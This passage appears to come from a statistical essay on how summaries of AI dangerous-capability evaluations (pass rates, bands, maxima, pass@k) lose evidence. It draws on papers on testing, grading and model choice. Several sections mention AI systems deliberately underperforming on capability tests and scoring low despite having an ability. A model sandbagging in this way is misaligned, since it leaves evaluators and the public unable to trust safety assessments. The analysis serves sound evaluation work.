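Gayen and Kumar discuss a *Student* distribution, which resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails, and for which the whole sample is again necessary. They also show how to estimate its centre and spread from just the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares, by maximising a different function in place of the likelihood. They propose calling the two sums sufficient *with respect to that method*. It matters which sense of "sufficient" a report uses, because these two sums let a reader reproduce one particular estimate but not the likelihood ratio that a threshold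 decision requires.

A list of fifty times fits on one line of a spreadsheet, and a developer can publish it as safely as a list of marks. Each time or cost is more useful beside the mark for the same attempt. In the configuration where 5% of runs used 83% of the tokens, failed attempts used almost all the tokens, so the average cost of an attempt was a poor guide to the cost of a success. Costs also vary between attempts at the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran coding agents four times on each problem and found that the most expensive run generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

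### Sessions that share a hidden state

Attempts are often less independent than they look because an unrecorded factor affected several of them at once. For example, evaluators might run ten attempts in two sessions of five. Each session has a 50% chance of a broken tool, which makes every attempt in that session fail. When the tool works, an AI model above the threshold passes 80% of attempts and one below it passes 40%.

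Now suppose the model passes four attempts. The report is "4 of 10" however the passes are split between the two sessions. If all four came in one session, they favour "above" by about 5 to 1, because the tool was probably broken in the other session and the model passed four out of five attempts with a working tool. If two came in each session, they favour "below" by about 46 to 1, because the tool evidently worked both times and the model still passed only two out of five in each.

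The number of passes in each session is sufficient here. If all ten attempts had taken place in one session, the total would have been enough, because every order of four passes and six failures is equally probable whatever the tool's state. A total loses evidence when it combines attempts made under different hidden states.

### Tasks with different success rates

The same thing happens when tasks differ in ways that their known difficulty doesn't explain. A model with an average success rate of 1% on 100 tasks may have a 1% chance on every task, or it may always solve one task and never solve the others. The two cases are equivalent for a user who makes one attempt at a random task. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at each task would solve about 63 tasks on average in the first case and only one in the second.

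| How the success rates vary (average 1%) | Expected share of tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Every task at 1% | 63% |
| Moderate spread: beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99 | 50% |
| Wide spread: beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 | 22% |
| One task in 100 always solved, the rest never | 1% |

(The *beta distribution* is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) The first figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. The average is almost no help in judging a threshold about what someone could achieve by trying repeatedly.

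The total can even favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks and passes ten in all. If its pass rate is 1% on every task, the chance of exactly ten passes is about 13%. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, ten passes are certain. The total therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 8 to 1, even if the ten passes came on ten different tasks, which would make that hypothesis impossible.

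Evaluators have two common measures of repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do, each averaged over the tasks. As *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows, pass@1 is simply the average success rate, while larger values of k require the number of successes on each task. With c successes in m attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which all succeeded,

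C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

The two measures can rank AI models differently. *Bank-World* (2026) tested several models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six of those every time. The number of tasks solved at least once is the relevant measure for an attacker who can discard failures, and the number solved every time is the relevant one for whether a model could run an operation unsupervised.

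If the tasks are a random sample from some larger pool, a fairly short report covers both. Each task independently yields between 0 and 8 successes, so the number of tasks with each possible result is sufficient for the whole distribution of success rates, and the report can give nine numbers instead of 200 marks. If the number of attempts varies from task to task, the report has to give it along with the successes. If a threshold concerns one particular task, such as a step that blocks most weapon-makers, readers need to know how many successes each task had.

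Even a complete report of eight attempts per task cannot determine what would happen in 100. The probability of each number of successes in eight attempts is an average, across tasks, of a polynomial of degree eight in the success rate. The results therefore depend on the distribution of success rates only through its first eight moments, which are the averages of the rate, its square, its cube and so on up to its eighth power. If two distributions share these moments, adding more tasks cannot distinguish them, though they may imply different results for longer runs of attempts.

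The Gemini model failed all 48 attempts at six of the tasks, but a run this short gives only weak evidence that it can't solve them. That result is only about 1.6 times as probable if the tasks are impossible for the model as it is if the model has a 1% success rate on each. Yet with 100 attempts at each task, the model would solve none of them if they were impossible and nearly four on average if its success rate were 1%.

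Forecasts for larger numbers of attempts therefore depend on an assumption about how success rates are distributed across problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a beta distribution and fits it to the numbers of successes and attempts on each problem. Under this assumption, enough attempts would solve every problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds a group of tasks that the model cannot solve, so its forecasts level off below 100%. When a dangerous success is rare, the choice between these two assumptions could determine whether the model is judged to have crossed the threshold, and the counts from a small number of attempts may fit both.

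*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) estimates the distribution of success rates directly from 128 attempts at each prompt, without assuming its shape. It also warns against treating the observed rate on each prompt as the true one, which mistakes chance variation for real differences. If every task had a true rate of 1%, for example, eight attempts at each would give an observed rate of 0% on about 92% of them and 12.5% on most of the others. The tasks would seem to fall into two groups even though their true rates were identical. Readers can correct for this if a developer publishes the counts, but not if it publishes only a list of percentages without the number of attempts.

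### When the best result is what counts

Some families outside the exponential class have a very short sufficient statistic because the parameter limits which results are possible. The theorem's condition on the support excludes these families. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* cites the uniform distribution as the standard counterexample to versions of the theorem that omit this condition.

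Let ability cap performance, so that a model of ability θ gets scores spread uniformly between 0 and θ. Each score has density 1/θ if it is no higher than θ, and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of n scores is therefore

1/θⁿ if the highest score is at most θ, and 0 if it is not.

The highest score is a sufficient statistic once the number of scores is known. The mean is not sufficient, because two sets of ten scores can both average 0.55 while one has a maximum of 0.95 and the other 1.05, and only the second set rules out an ability of 1.0.

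Suppose we test θ = 1.2 against θ = 1.0 and all ten scores are below 1.0. The likelihood ratio for the higher ability is (1/1.2)¹⁰, or about 0.16, which is moderate evidence against it. A single score above 1.0 would rule out θ = 1.0, because a model of that ability could never produce it. If every score is below 1.0, more scores give stronger reassurance. Three scores give a ratio of 0.58, and thirty give 0.004.

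The maximum can remain sufficient even if the scores are not uniform. Low scores can be more common than high ones, for example, as long as a higher ability raises the cap without changing the relative frequency of any two scores already below it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a model of dangerous-capability testing on this idea. They rank tests on a single scale by the severity of the danger each can detect, and assume that an AI system fails every test above its true level. It can also fail tests below that level, because testing is imperfect. Their estimate of the danger is the highest level at which the system passed. This estimate can never be too high, so they describe it as a lower bound on what the system can do.

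The quality of the tests enters through a *sensitivity* r(u), the rate at which tests at level u detect a system that is capable of that level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level z is then

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from z to y.

If r(u) = n/u, the integral is n log(y/z) and the probability is (z/y)ⁿ. This is the distribution of the highest of n uniform scores, so the ratio of 0.16 above is also the probability that tests of this sensitivity miss a system of level 1.2 when the threshold is 1.0.

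In Bova and colleagues' model, the highest pass is sufficient if passes at different levels are independent and the sensitivity is known and does not depend on y. The probability of any pattern of passes is then a factor that does not involve y, multiplied by exp(−∫₀ʸ r(u) du), provided that y is at least as high as the highest pass. Reporting how many easier tests the system passed would add no information about y, but a reader needs the sensitivity function to interpret the absence of higher passes.

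In their simulations, the chance of missing a threshold crossing depends heavily on that function. They use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When sensitivity is the same at all levels, even the weaker set has just under a 10% chance of never detecting that systems have crossed the threshold as they improve from 5 to 10. If testing almost stops above level 6, that chance rises to about 40% for the weaker set and is about 10% for the stronger one. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A report that "the highest level passed was 4.8" could come from any of these test programmes.

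Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and the maximum's role depends on two of them. One is that more capable systems do no better on the easier tests. Item response models assume the opposite, that the chance of passing every item rises with ability, so under those models failures on easier tests are evidence too. The other is that systems do not deliberately underperform. If they did, the assumed link between a system's level and its chance of passing the tests below it would no longer hold.

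The other assumption is that a system never passes a test above its true level. Suppose instead that each of the ten scores has a 2% chance of being a grading error, and that errors are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.5. One score between 1.0 and 1.2, with the other nine below 1.0, now favours the higher ability by about 12 to 1 instead of proving it. Two such scores, with the other eight below 1.0, favour it by about 920 to 1. The maximum can be the same in both cases, so it is no longer sufficient, and a report has to include the number of scores above 1.0. When a claim rests on one remarkable success, readers also have good reason to ask for the transcript, which may show whether the success was real.

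## How much evidence an insufficient summary loses

An insufficient report may lose almost all the evidence in the transcripts or hardly any. Statisticians measure the loss either by its average over the results a model might produce or by its effect on the decision it harms most. The two measures can rank the same two reports differently.

### Evidence in the report and evidence left behind

Likelihood ratios from independent tests multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes logarithms convenient for measuring evidence. The unit for natural logarithms is the *nat*. One nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and a ratio of 10 corresponds to about 2.3 nats.

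Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Claude Shannon's definition of information. The measure that now carries their names is the average log likelihood ratio under the first of two distributions. For discrete data, the definition in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* becomes

I(P; Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible data x. This is the evidence for P over Q that an evaluator should expect to collect if P is true.

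Now suppose that a reader receives only the report t = T(x). By the multiplication rule, P(x) = P(t) × P(x | t), and the same holds for Q. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

log[P(x)/Q(x)] = log[P(t)/Q(t)] + log[P(x | t)/Q(x | t)].

Averaging each term under P gives the accounting rule:

evidence in the data = evidence in the report + evidence left in the data once the report is known.

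The last term is the Kullback–Leibler information between the two conditional distributions given t, averaged over the reports t that P would produce. It can't be negative, because log y is at most y − 1, so the average of log(Q/P) under P is at most 0. That average equals 0 only if the two distributions are the same. The last term is therefore zero exactly when the report is sufficient for P and Q.

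Ghurye (1968) proved a more general version of this rule in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields* and credited Kullback and Leibler with the original result in a more limited setting. Other functions can also replace the logarithm. *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* uses a wider class of measures, each of which averages a convex function of the likelihood ratio, to unify the different characterisations of sufficiency.

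*Single-Shot Compression for Hypothesis Testing* (Carpi, Garg and Erkip, 2021) proves the rule for reports that merge outcomes into groups, and concludes that merging outcomes loses little information if their likelihood ratios are similar. Finding the best grouping can take exponentially long, so the paper proposes repeatedly merging the two groups whose merger loses the least information. It also uses the Chernoff–Stein lemma, a classical result that relates nats to error rates. If evaluators hold the miss rate fixed and keep adding attempts, the lowest possible false-alarm rate falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the information per attempt. With success rates of 20% above the threshold and 5% below it, each attempt provides 0.14 nats when the true rate is 20%, so in the long run each further attempt cuts the false-alarm rate by about 13%.

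### A pass/fail band on fifty attempts

Fifty such attempts provide 7.0 nats of evidence on average if the true success rate is 20%. Suppose the developer reports only whether the model succeeded in less than 15% of them (seven or fewer). The report would be "below 15%" with probability 0.997 for a model with a 5% success rate, and 0.190 for a model with a 20% rate. "Below 15%" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.19, or about 5 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, while "15% or more" has a ratio of about 254 to 1 in favour of the higher rate.

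| Successes in 50 | Likelihood ratio from the count | Likelihood ratio from the band |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 48 | 254 |
| 10 | about 1,100 | 254 |

Seven successes are evidence of 10 to 1 for the higher rate, but the developer can truthfully publish just the band, which is evidence of 5 to 1 against it. A sceptic who initially gave the higher rate a 10% probability would raise that to 53% after seeing the count, but lower it to 2% after seeing only the band.

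Yet on average the band does not look so bad. If the true rate is 20%, it carries

0.190 × log 0.19 + 0.810 × log 254 ≈ 4.2 nats,

which is 60% of the evidence in the count. Splitting up the missing 2.8 nats shows how this is compatible with the reversal. About 2.3 of them come from results of eight or more successes. There the band understates a case that it still gets right, since a ratio of 254 in place of 1,100 would change few decisions. The lower band accounts for only 0.5 nats, because a model with a 20% rate rarely lands there. When it does, however, it has six or seven successes about three-quarters of the time, and the band then points the wrong way. The overall chance of such a reversal is 14%.

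The band's ratio is an average of the ratios for the counts in it, weighted by how often a model with the lower success rate would produce each count within the band. Such a model has four successes or fewer in 90% of its tests that land in the lower band, so those counts get 90% of the weight and the ratio of 10 for seven successes hardly affects the average.

The loss also depends on which hypothesis is true. If the true rate is 5%, the count provides 4.7 nats of evidence for that rate on average, while the band provides only 1.6. Three successes in 50 favour the lower rate by 50 to 1, but reporting only "below 15%" reduces that ratio to 5 to 1. A developer with a safe model therefore has its own reason to publish the count.

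Moving the boundary changes all these figures:

| Lower band | Nats kept if the rate is 20% (of 7.0) | Nats kept if the rate is 5% (of 4.7) | Counts that the band reverses | Chance of a reversal if the rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2.9 | 2.8 | none | 0% |
| 7 or fewer | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6, 7 | 14% |
| 8 or fewer | 4.4 | 1.2 | 6, 7, 8 | 26% |

The boundary in the last row keeps the most evidence on average when the rate is 20%, but it also produces the most reversals. One of these is for eight successes, which favour the higher rate by 48 to 1. An evaluator who chose the boundary to maximise this average would make the report worse in the cases where the decision is close.

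### How much worse can a decision become?

The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of data by the decisions they allow. He defined an *experiment* as a family of distributions, one for each value of the parameter. One experiment is at least as informative as another if, in every decision problem, for any decision rule that uses the second, some rule that uses the first does at least as well whatever the true parameter. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone could generate the second experiment's data from the first's, adding only randomness that does not depend on the parameter.

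Transcripts are at least as informative as any report computed from them. A sufficient report is just as informative as the transcripts, because its reader can generate substitute data as described earlier.

Two insufficient reports may not be comparable at all. Take two readers who both start at 10%, one of whom regards a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm and the other as equally bad. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, their expected losses are:

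| Reader's view of a miss | No test | Band "5 or fewer" | Band "7 or fewer" | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 0.90 | 0.082 | 0.193 | 0.082 |
| Equally bad | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

For the first reader, the band "5 or fewer" is as good as the exact count, because that reader wants safeguards at six or more successes and the band shows whether the model reached six. The band "7 or fewer" more than doubles this reader's expected loss. The second reader wants safeguards only at seven or more successes and does better with "7 or fewer" than with "5 or fewer". Neither band is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, so a developer who publishes only one of them favors some readers over others.

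Lucien Le Cam, another statistician, turned the comparison into a number called the *deficiency*. A reader could use the report alone to generate substitute data that are as realistic as possible. The deficiency is the largest remaining error in the probability of any event, under whichever hypothesis the substitute data fit worst. If losses run from 0 to 1, then for any decision rule that uses the full data, some rule that uses only the report has an expected loss that is higher by at most the deficiency, whichever hypothesis is true.

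For the two success rates, the band "7 or fewer" has a deficiency of 0.128 relative to the count. The loss is greatest for the rule "at least five successes", which has a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and a miss rate of 1.8%. The closest rule that uses only the band raises the alarm after every report of "15% or more" and after a random 23% of the reports of "below 15%". Its error rates are 23.2% and 14.7%, each 12.8 points higher. By Le Cam's measure, the band "5 or fewer" is about four times better, with a deficiency of 0.031, although it keeps less evidence on average when the rate is 20%.

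Both figures apply to only two hypotheses. Models with success rates of 50% and 100% would both score "15% or more" almost every time, so a reader who saw only the band could not tell them apart, while a reader with the counts easily could. Any rule based on the band would be wrong about one of the two models at least about half the time. If the reader cares about every possible success rate, the deficiency is therefore at least about one half.

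### One bit per attempt

The band reduces fifty attempts to a single bit. Grading compresses less, since it keeps one bit, pass or fail, for each attempt. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2023), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, bound the loss from this kind of compression when someone must tell which of two fully known distributions is true, with error probabilities that add up to at most 10%. If n observations are enough in full detail, then about n log n are enough at one well-chosen bit each, up to a constant factor, and some pairs of distributions need that many. A grading scale with D levels reduces the extra factor to (log n)/D, so with about log n levels the number of observations needed grows by at most a constant factor.

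The bit has to be a cut on the likelihood ratio: outcomes above some ratio count as a pass and the rest as a failure. A blog post, *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), describes an example from the end of the 1951 paper. Under one hypothesis four outcomes each have probability 25%, and under the other they have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The likelihood ratios are 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the Kullback–Leibler information in the two directions gives 0.457 nats per observation, and the possible ways of lumping the outcomes into two groups keep very different shares of it:

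| Grouping | Share of the information kept |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | 91% |
| 1 against the rest | 60% |
| 3 against the rest | 36% |
| 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 | 9% |
| 2 against the rest | 3% |

The two best groupings are both cuts on the likelihood ratio. (According to the post, the paper names "1 against the rest" as the best, but with these probabilities it comes second.)

A cut on the likelihood ratio can still be in the wrong place. The obvious choice is to cut at 1 and record only which hypothesis each outcome favours, a procedure known as Scheffé's test. Pensia and colleagues give a case where it fails badly. With one set of numbers for their example, the outcomes have these probabilities:

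| Hypothesis | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1% | 48% | 51% |
| Safe | 0% | 50% | 50% |

One instance of outcome 1 proves that the model is dangerous, and about 230 attempts give a dangerous model a 90% chance of producing one. The cut at 1 lumps this outcome with outcome 3, which is almost equally common under both hypotheses. The evaluator then has to distinguish a rate of 52% from one of 50%, which takes about 6,800 attempts. If outcome 1 were ten times rarer, the number of attempts needed would grow about tenfold with the good cut and a hundredfold with the cut at 1.

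Pensia and colleagues find a good cut using the *squared Hellinger distance*, the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all outcomes. The number of observations needed is one divided by this distance, up to a constant factor. They sort the outcomes into four ranges by likelihood ratio: below 1/2, from 1/2 to 1, from 1 to 2, and above 2. One of these ranges must contribute at least a quarter of the distance.

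If it is the range above 2, a cut at 2 works, because the merged group still has a ratio of at least 2. The range from 1 to 2 needs a longer argument. An outcome whose ratio is 1 + d contributes roughly d² times its probability to the distance. A cut at 1 + d keeps at least about d² times the total probability of the outcomes above the cut, so lowering the cut includes more outcomes but reduces the d² factor. The values of d² that matter span only about log n doublings. If every cut kept much less than a 1/log n share of the distance, the contributions from all the doublings could not add up to the whole, so some cut keeps at least about that share. The same argument covers the two ranges below 1, with the hypotheses swapped.

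The guarantee describes how fast the requirement grows, but its constant is too loose to help plan a test, because the proof allows the squared distance to shrink by a factor of 1,800. Real losses are usually far smaller, and evaluators can compute them. In the earlier example with failures, partial successes and full successes, a grader who passes both partial and full successes keeps 92% of the average evidence for high ability over low when the ability is high. A grader who passes only full successes keeps 75%. Making up for the lost evidence would take about 9% more attempts in the first case and 34% more in the second.

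The theorem's restriction to two hypotheses matters more. An evaluator with full detail needs a number of observations that grows like log M to identify the right one of M distributions. Pensia and colleagues show that with one bit per observation, the number can grow like M, even if the evaluator chooses each cut after seeing the earlier bits. A pass mark that works well for distinguishing two ability levels may therefore work poorly for placing a model on a scale with many levels.

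### Later extensions

The result above treats the two hypotheses evenly, which suits a reader who starts at 50%, but many readers start out thinking a dangerous capability unlikely. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) derives how many observations are needed when the hypotheses aren't equally likely, and shows that the number can depend heavily on which one is less likely. Suppose a safe model never succeeds at a task and a dangerous one succeeds 1% of the time. To be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, a reader who gives danger a 1% chance needs about 230 attempts, while a reader who gives safety a 1% chance needs about 690, because it takes a longer run of failures to overcome the initial suspicion.

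Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, tightened the earlier bound on how many extra observations one-bit reports require. They removed a term that grew as the prior became more lopsided. The remaining logarithmic factor is the same for a sceptic as for an undecided reader, provided that the permitted error is at most a sixteenth of the smaller prior probability, and a matching example shows that it cannot be improved in general. They also proved that choosing each cutoff after seeing earlier results reduces the number of observations by a factor of about four at most. An evaluator can therefore fix one grading rule at the start without losing much.

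Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal e-variables under constraints*, study reports that remain valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop. An *e-variable* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the model is safe, so its chance of reaching 20 is then at most 5%. They show that the best e-variable with only two possible values is again a cut on the likelihood ratio. If the two values are u₁ and u₀, the cut falls at

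(u₁ − u₀) / (log u₁ − log u₀).

For the fifty attempts, splitting the results into "8 or fewer" and "9 or more" gives values of 0.31 and about 916, which put the cut at a ratio of about 115. This is between the ratios for eight successes (48) and nine (228), as it should be. Because counts are whole numbers, some neighbouring boundaries also satisfy the formula, so the evaluator has to compare them directly.

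Saha and Ramdas extend the result to composite hypotheses that have a *least favourable pair*, one distribution from each side that together make the problem hardest. For "a success rate of at most 5%" against "at least 20%", the pair is 5% and 20%, so the same boundary is best in the worst case. If the threshold has no gap, such as "below 10%" against "10% or more", the two sides are practically indistinguishable in the worst case, and no boundary helps. Other problems have no least favourable pair. In one, where the null hypothesis limits only the average of the observations, Saha and Ramdas found that capping the best uncapped e-variable did not give the best capped one.

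### Completion and progress in a laboratory trial

Evaluators rarely know both distributions in practice, but a large trial shows what a pass/fail endpoint can leave out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

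The main endpoint was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

"No significant difference" accurately describes this result, but the interval includes both a large hindrance and more than a doubling. The nine completions favour "no effect" over "AI doubles the completion rate" by only about 2.6 to 1, when each hypothesis is paired with its best-fitting baseline rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

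The same participants left much fuller records. Hong and colleagues also analysed each task separately. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill.

| Outcome | Rate with AI divided by rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
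| Success at a typical task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembled DNA successfully | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Produced virus successfully | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |

The pooled model changes the best estimate for the core sequence from a 21% reduction to a 32% increase, and its interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale. Some of that precision comes from the model's assumption that AI has related effects on the different tasks rather than from the extra data, and the intervals also depend on a prior. The upper limit falls only from 2.62 to 2.35, so for a threshold that depends on whether AI *could* be giving novices substantial help, the two analyses rule out nearly the same large effects.

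Recording only whether participants succeeded leaves out the evidence in how quickly they did so. For growing cells, the interval for AI's effect on success just includes no effect. But participants with AI succeeded about 6.0 days earlier on average within the study period, with an interval from 1.0 to 11.1 days.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI group was ahead at all but one, the final step of assembling DNA. In a model of how far each participant got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. The results for the 21 steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can persist through a whole task.

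The record of steps includes the completion result, so by the accounting rule it contains at least as much evidence about the effect of AI as that result alone. But using the record to judge whether novices could finish requires an assumption about how early progress relates to completion, and AI might help people begin a protocol without helping them through its hardest part. The DNA task gives some reason for this worry. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the others, because the AI models often generated wrong sequences and reagents.

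## When the statistical model is itself in doubt

The losses in the previous section all arose under a statistical model that every reader accepted. In practice, readers may disagree about the statistical model. One may think that an AI model scored low because it lacks an ability, while another suspects that it has the ability and didn't use it. Each can write down a statistical model in which the total score is sufficient, but the total generally can't settle which of them is right.

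### Sufficient in both models, but not between them

To compare two statistical models with unknown parameters, a Bayesian reader averages each model's likelihood over a prior distribution, as the two readers did earlier for "at least 10%". The *Bayes factor* for model 1 against model 2 is the ratio of two such averages:

B(x) = ∫ f₁(x; θ₁) π₁(θ₁) dθ₁ / ∫ f₂(x; θ₂) π₂(θ₂) dθ₂.

It updates the odds of the two models just as a likelihood ratio would.

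Now suppose that the report T is sufficient in both models. Each likelihood then factorises as before, with hᵢ(x) as the probability of the data given the report:

fᵢ(x; θᵢ) = Pᵢ(T = t; θᵢ) × hᵢ(x).

Each hᵢ(x) therefore comes outside its integral, which leaves

full-data Bayes factor = summary Bayes factor × h₁(x)/h₂(x).

The factor h is the probability of the full test data given the report. It always cancels from the likelihood ratio when comparing parameter values within a single model. When comparing two models, each with its own h, the factors cancel only if both models give the data the same probability once the report is known.

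Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, used this identity to warn users of *approximate Bayesian computation*. Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, describe it as a class of methods for problems where the likelihood has no formula or takes too long to compute. The researcher simulates many data sets from each model and keeps those whose summaries are close to the observed one. Each model's share of the kept simulations estimates its posterior probability. Even with unlimited computing power, the method can only reach the summary Bayes factor.

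Robert and colleagues' simplest example has two models for a list of counts. Suppose that evaluators count the errors in each of three runs of a long task. In the *Poisson* model, errors occur independently at a steady rate, and a run has y errors with probability e^(−λ)λ^y/y!. In the *geometric* model, a run always has the same chance p of finishing without a further error, so the probability is p(1 − p)^y. For n runs with S errors in all, the likelihoods are

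e^(−nλ) λ^S / (y₁! × … × yₙ!) and pⁿ(1 − p)^S.

Both involve the parameter only through S and n, so the total is sufficient in each model.

The models differ in how a given total of errors is spread over the runs. Under the Poisson model, each error is equally likely to fall in any run, independently of the others, while under the geometric model every possible split is equally likely. Six errors can be split among three runs in 28 ways. The split (2, 2, 2) has probability 90/729 under the Poisson model and 1/28 under the geometric, so the correction factor h₁/h₂ is about 3.5. For (6, 0, 0), the Poisson probability is only 1/729, and the factor is about 0.038.

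Robert and colleagues compute the Bayes factors by giving λ an exponential prior with mean 1 and p a uniform prior. With these priors, a total of six in three runs gives a summary Bayes factor of 1.33 in favour of the Poisson model.

| Errors in the three runs | Correction factor | Full-data Bayes factor for Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
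| 5, 1, 0 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.038 | 0.051 |

The evidence in the first row is 90 times as favourable to the Poisson model as the evidence in the last. A reader who starts at even odds and sees only "6 errors in 3 runs" gives the Poisson model a 57% chance in every case, but the full counts would justify probabilities ranging from 5% to 82%.

In this example, the report can be fixed by adding the product y₁! × … × yₙ!. The correction factor depends on the individual counts only through this product, so the total and the product together are sufficient for choosing between the models as well as for estimating λ or p. A similar fix works whenever both models are exponential families, because one can build a larger family that contains both and report its sufficient statistics. Robert and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, since most complex models have no short sufficient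 statistic.

### When more data do not help

One might hope that a long enough test would make up for a poor summary. For estimating a parameter it often does, because a larger sample pins down even an inefficient estimate. For choosing between models it may not. Robert and colleagues proved that, as the number of runs grows, the summary Bayes factor in the Poisson–geometric example settles at a finite value. With their priors that value is

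(1 + θ₀)² e^(−θ₀),

where θ₀ is the true average number of errors per run. (The formula printed in their paper has a further factor of 1/θ₀, which does not follow from these priors.) The limit is simply the ratio of the two prior densities at the true average. If that average is 2, the total favours the Poisson model by about 1.2 to 1 however many runs there are. If it is 10, the total favours the geometric model by about 180 to 1, even when the Poisson model is true, because the exponential prior made such a high average implausible.

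With the full counts, by contrast, if the Poisson model is true with an average of 2, each run adds about 0.2 nats of evidence for it, and fifty runs typically favour it by tens of thousands to one. Robert and colleagues simulated samples of fifty and found no relation between the two Bayes factors. In a second example, both models are normal with an unknown mean, but the spread is 0.1 in one and 10 in the other. The sample mean is sufficient in both, but the Bayes factor based on it tends to 1, which is no evidence for either model.

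*Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (Marin, Pillai and colleagues, 2011) gives a general condition for a summary Bayes factor to identify the true model. As the data accumulate, a typical summary approaches a long-run average. If only the true model can produce that average, the Bayes factor eventually selects the true model. If both models can produce it with suitable parameter values, the Bayes factor favours the model with the smaller *effective dimension*, roughly the number of parameters that the summary's average depends on, whichever model is true. If the dimensions are equal, the Bayes factor stays within fixed bounds, so more data never makes it decisive. The theorem requires some regularity conditions, which Marin and colleagues regard as mild.

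A wrong model that can match the average fits the summary about as well as the right one. The remaining difference is how thinly each model's prior spreads its probability over the possible averages, and a model with more parameters usually spreads it more thinly. A model that can't match the average misses it by a fixed distance while the random variation shrinks as data accumulate, so the model's probability falls toward zero.

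The main illustration compares a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, both with variance 1 and an unknown centre. If the centres are equal, the sample mean, median and variance have the same long-run values under both models. The posterior probability of the normal model, calculated from all three, looked much the same whichever model had generated the data, even with 1,000 observations. The *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of the observations from their own median, settles at about 0.67 for the normal distribution and 0.49 for the Laplace. Used alone, it identified the right model almost with certainty in large samples.

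Another of their examples compares a symmetric family of distributions with a wider family that also allows skewness. The 10th percentile alone could not separate the two, because either family can produce any value of it. The 10th and 90th percentiles together could separate them, and adding the 40th and 60th made little difference.

Marin and colleagues conclude that estimating a parameter and testing a model require different statistics. The ideal statistic for testing is *ancillary* within each model, meaning its distribution does not depend on the parameter, but has a different average in each. The median absolute deviation is ancillary here because moving the centre does not change it. Useful statistics of this kind are hard to find for complex models, so Marin and colleagues also propose fitting both models to the summary, simulating new data from each, and checking whether the average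 summaries differ. In a hundred trials, this check found no significant difference about 95% of the time when the report held only the mean, median and variance, and always found one when it included the median absolute deviation.

A summary can work well without being sufficient. Robert and colleagues also simulated genetic data under rival histories of three populations. In their first experiment, using 24 summary statistics nearly always led to the same choice of history as an approximation to the full-data answer. With only 15 of those statistics, 12% of the choices reversed, and in a harder experiment 26% did. With much more genetic data, every choice based on the summaries was correct.

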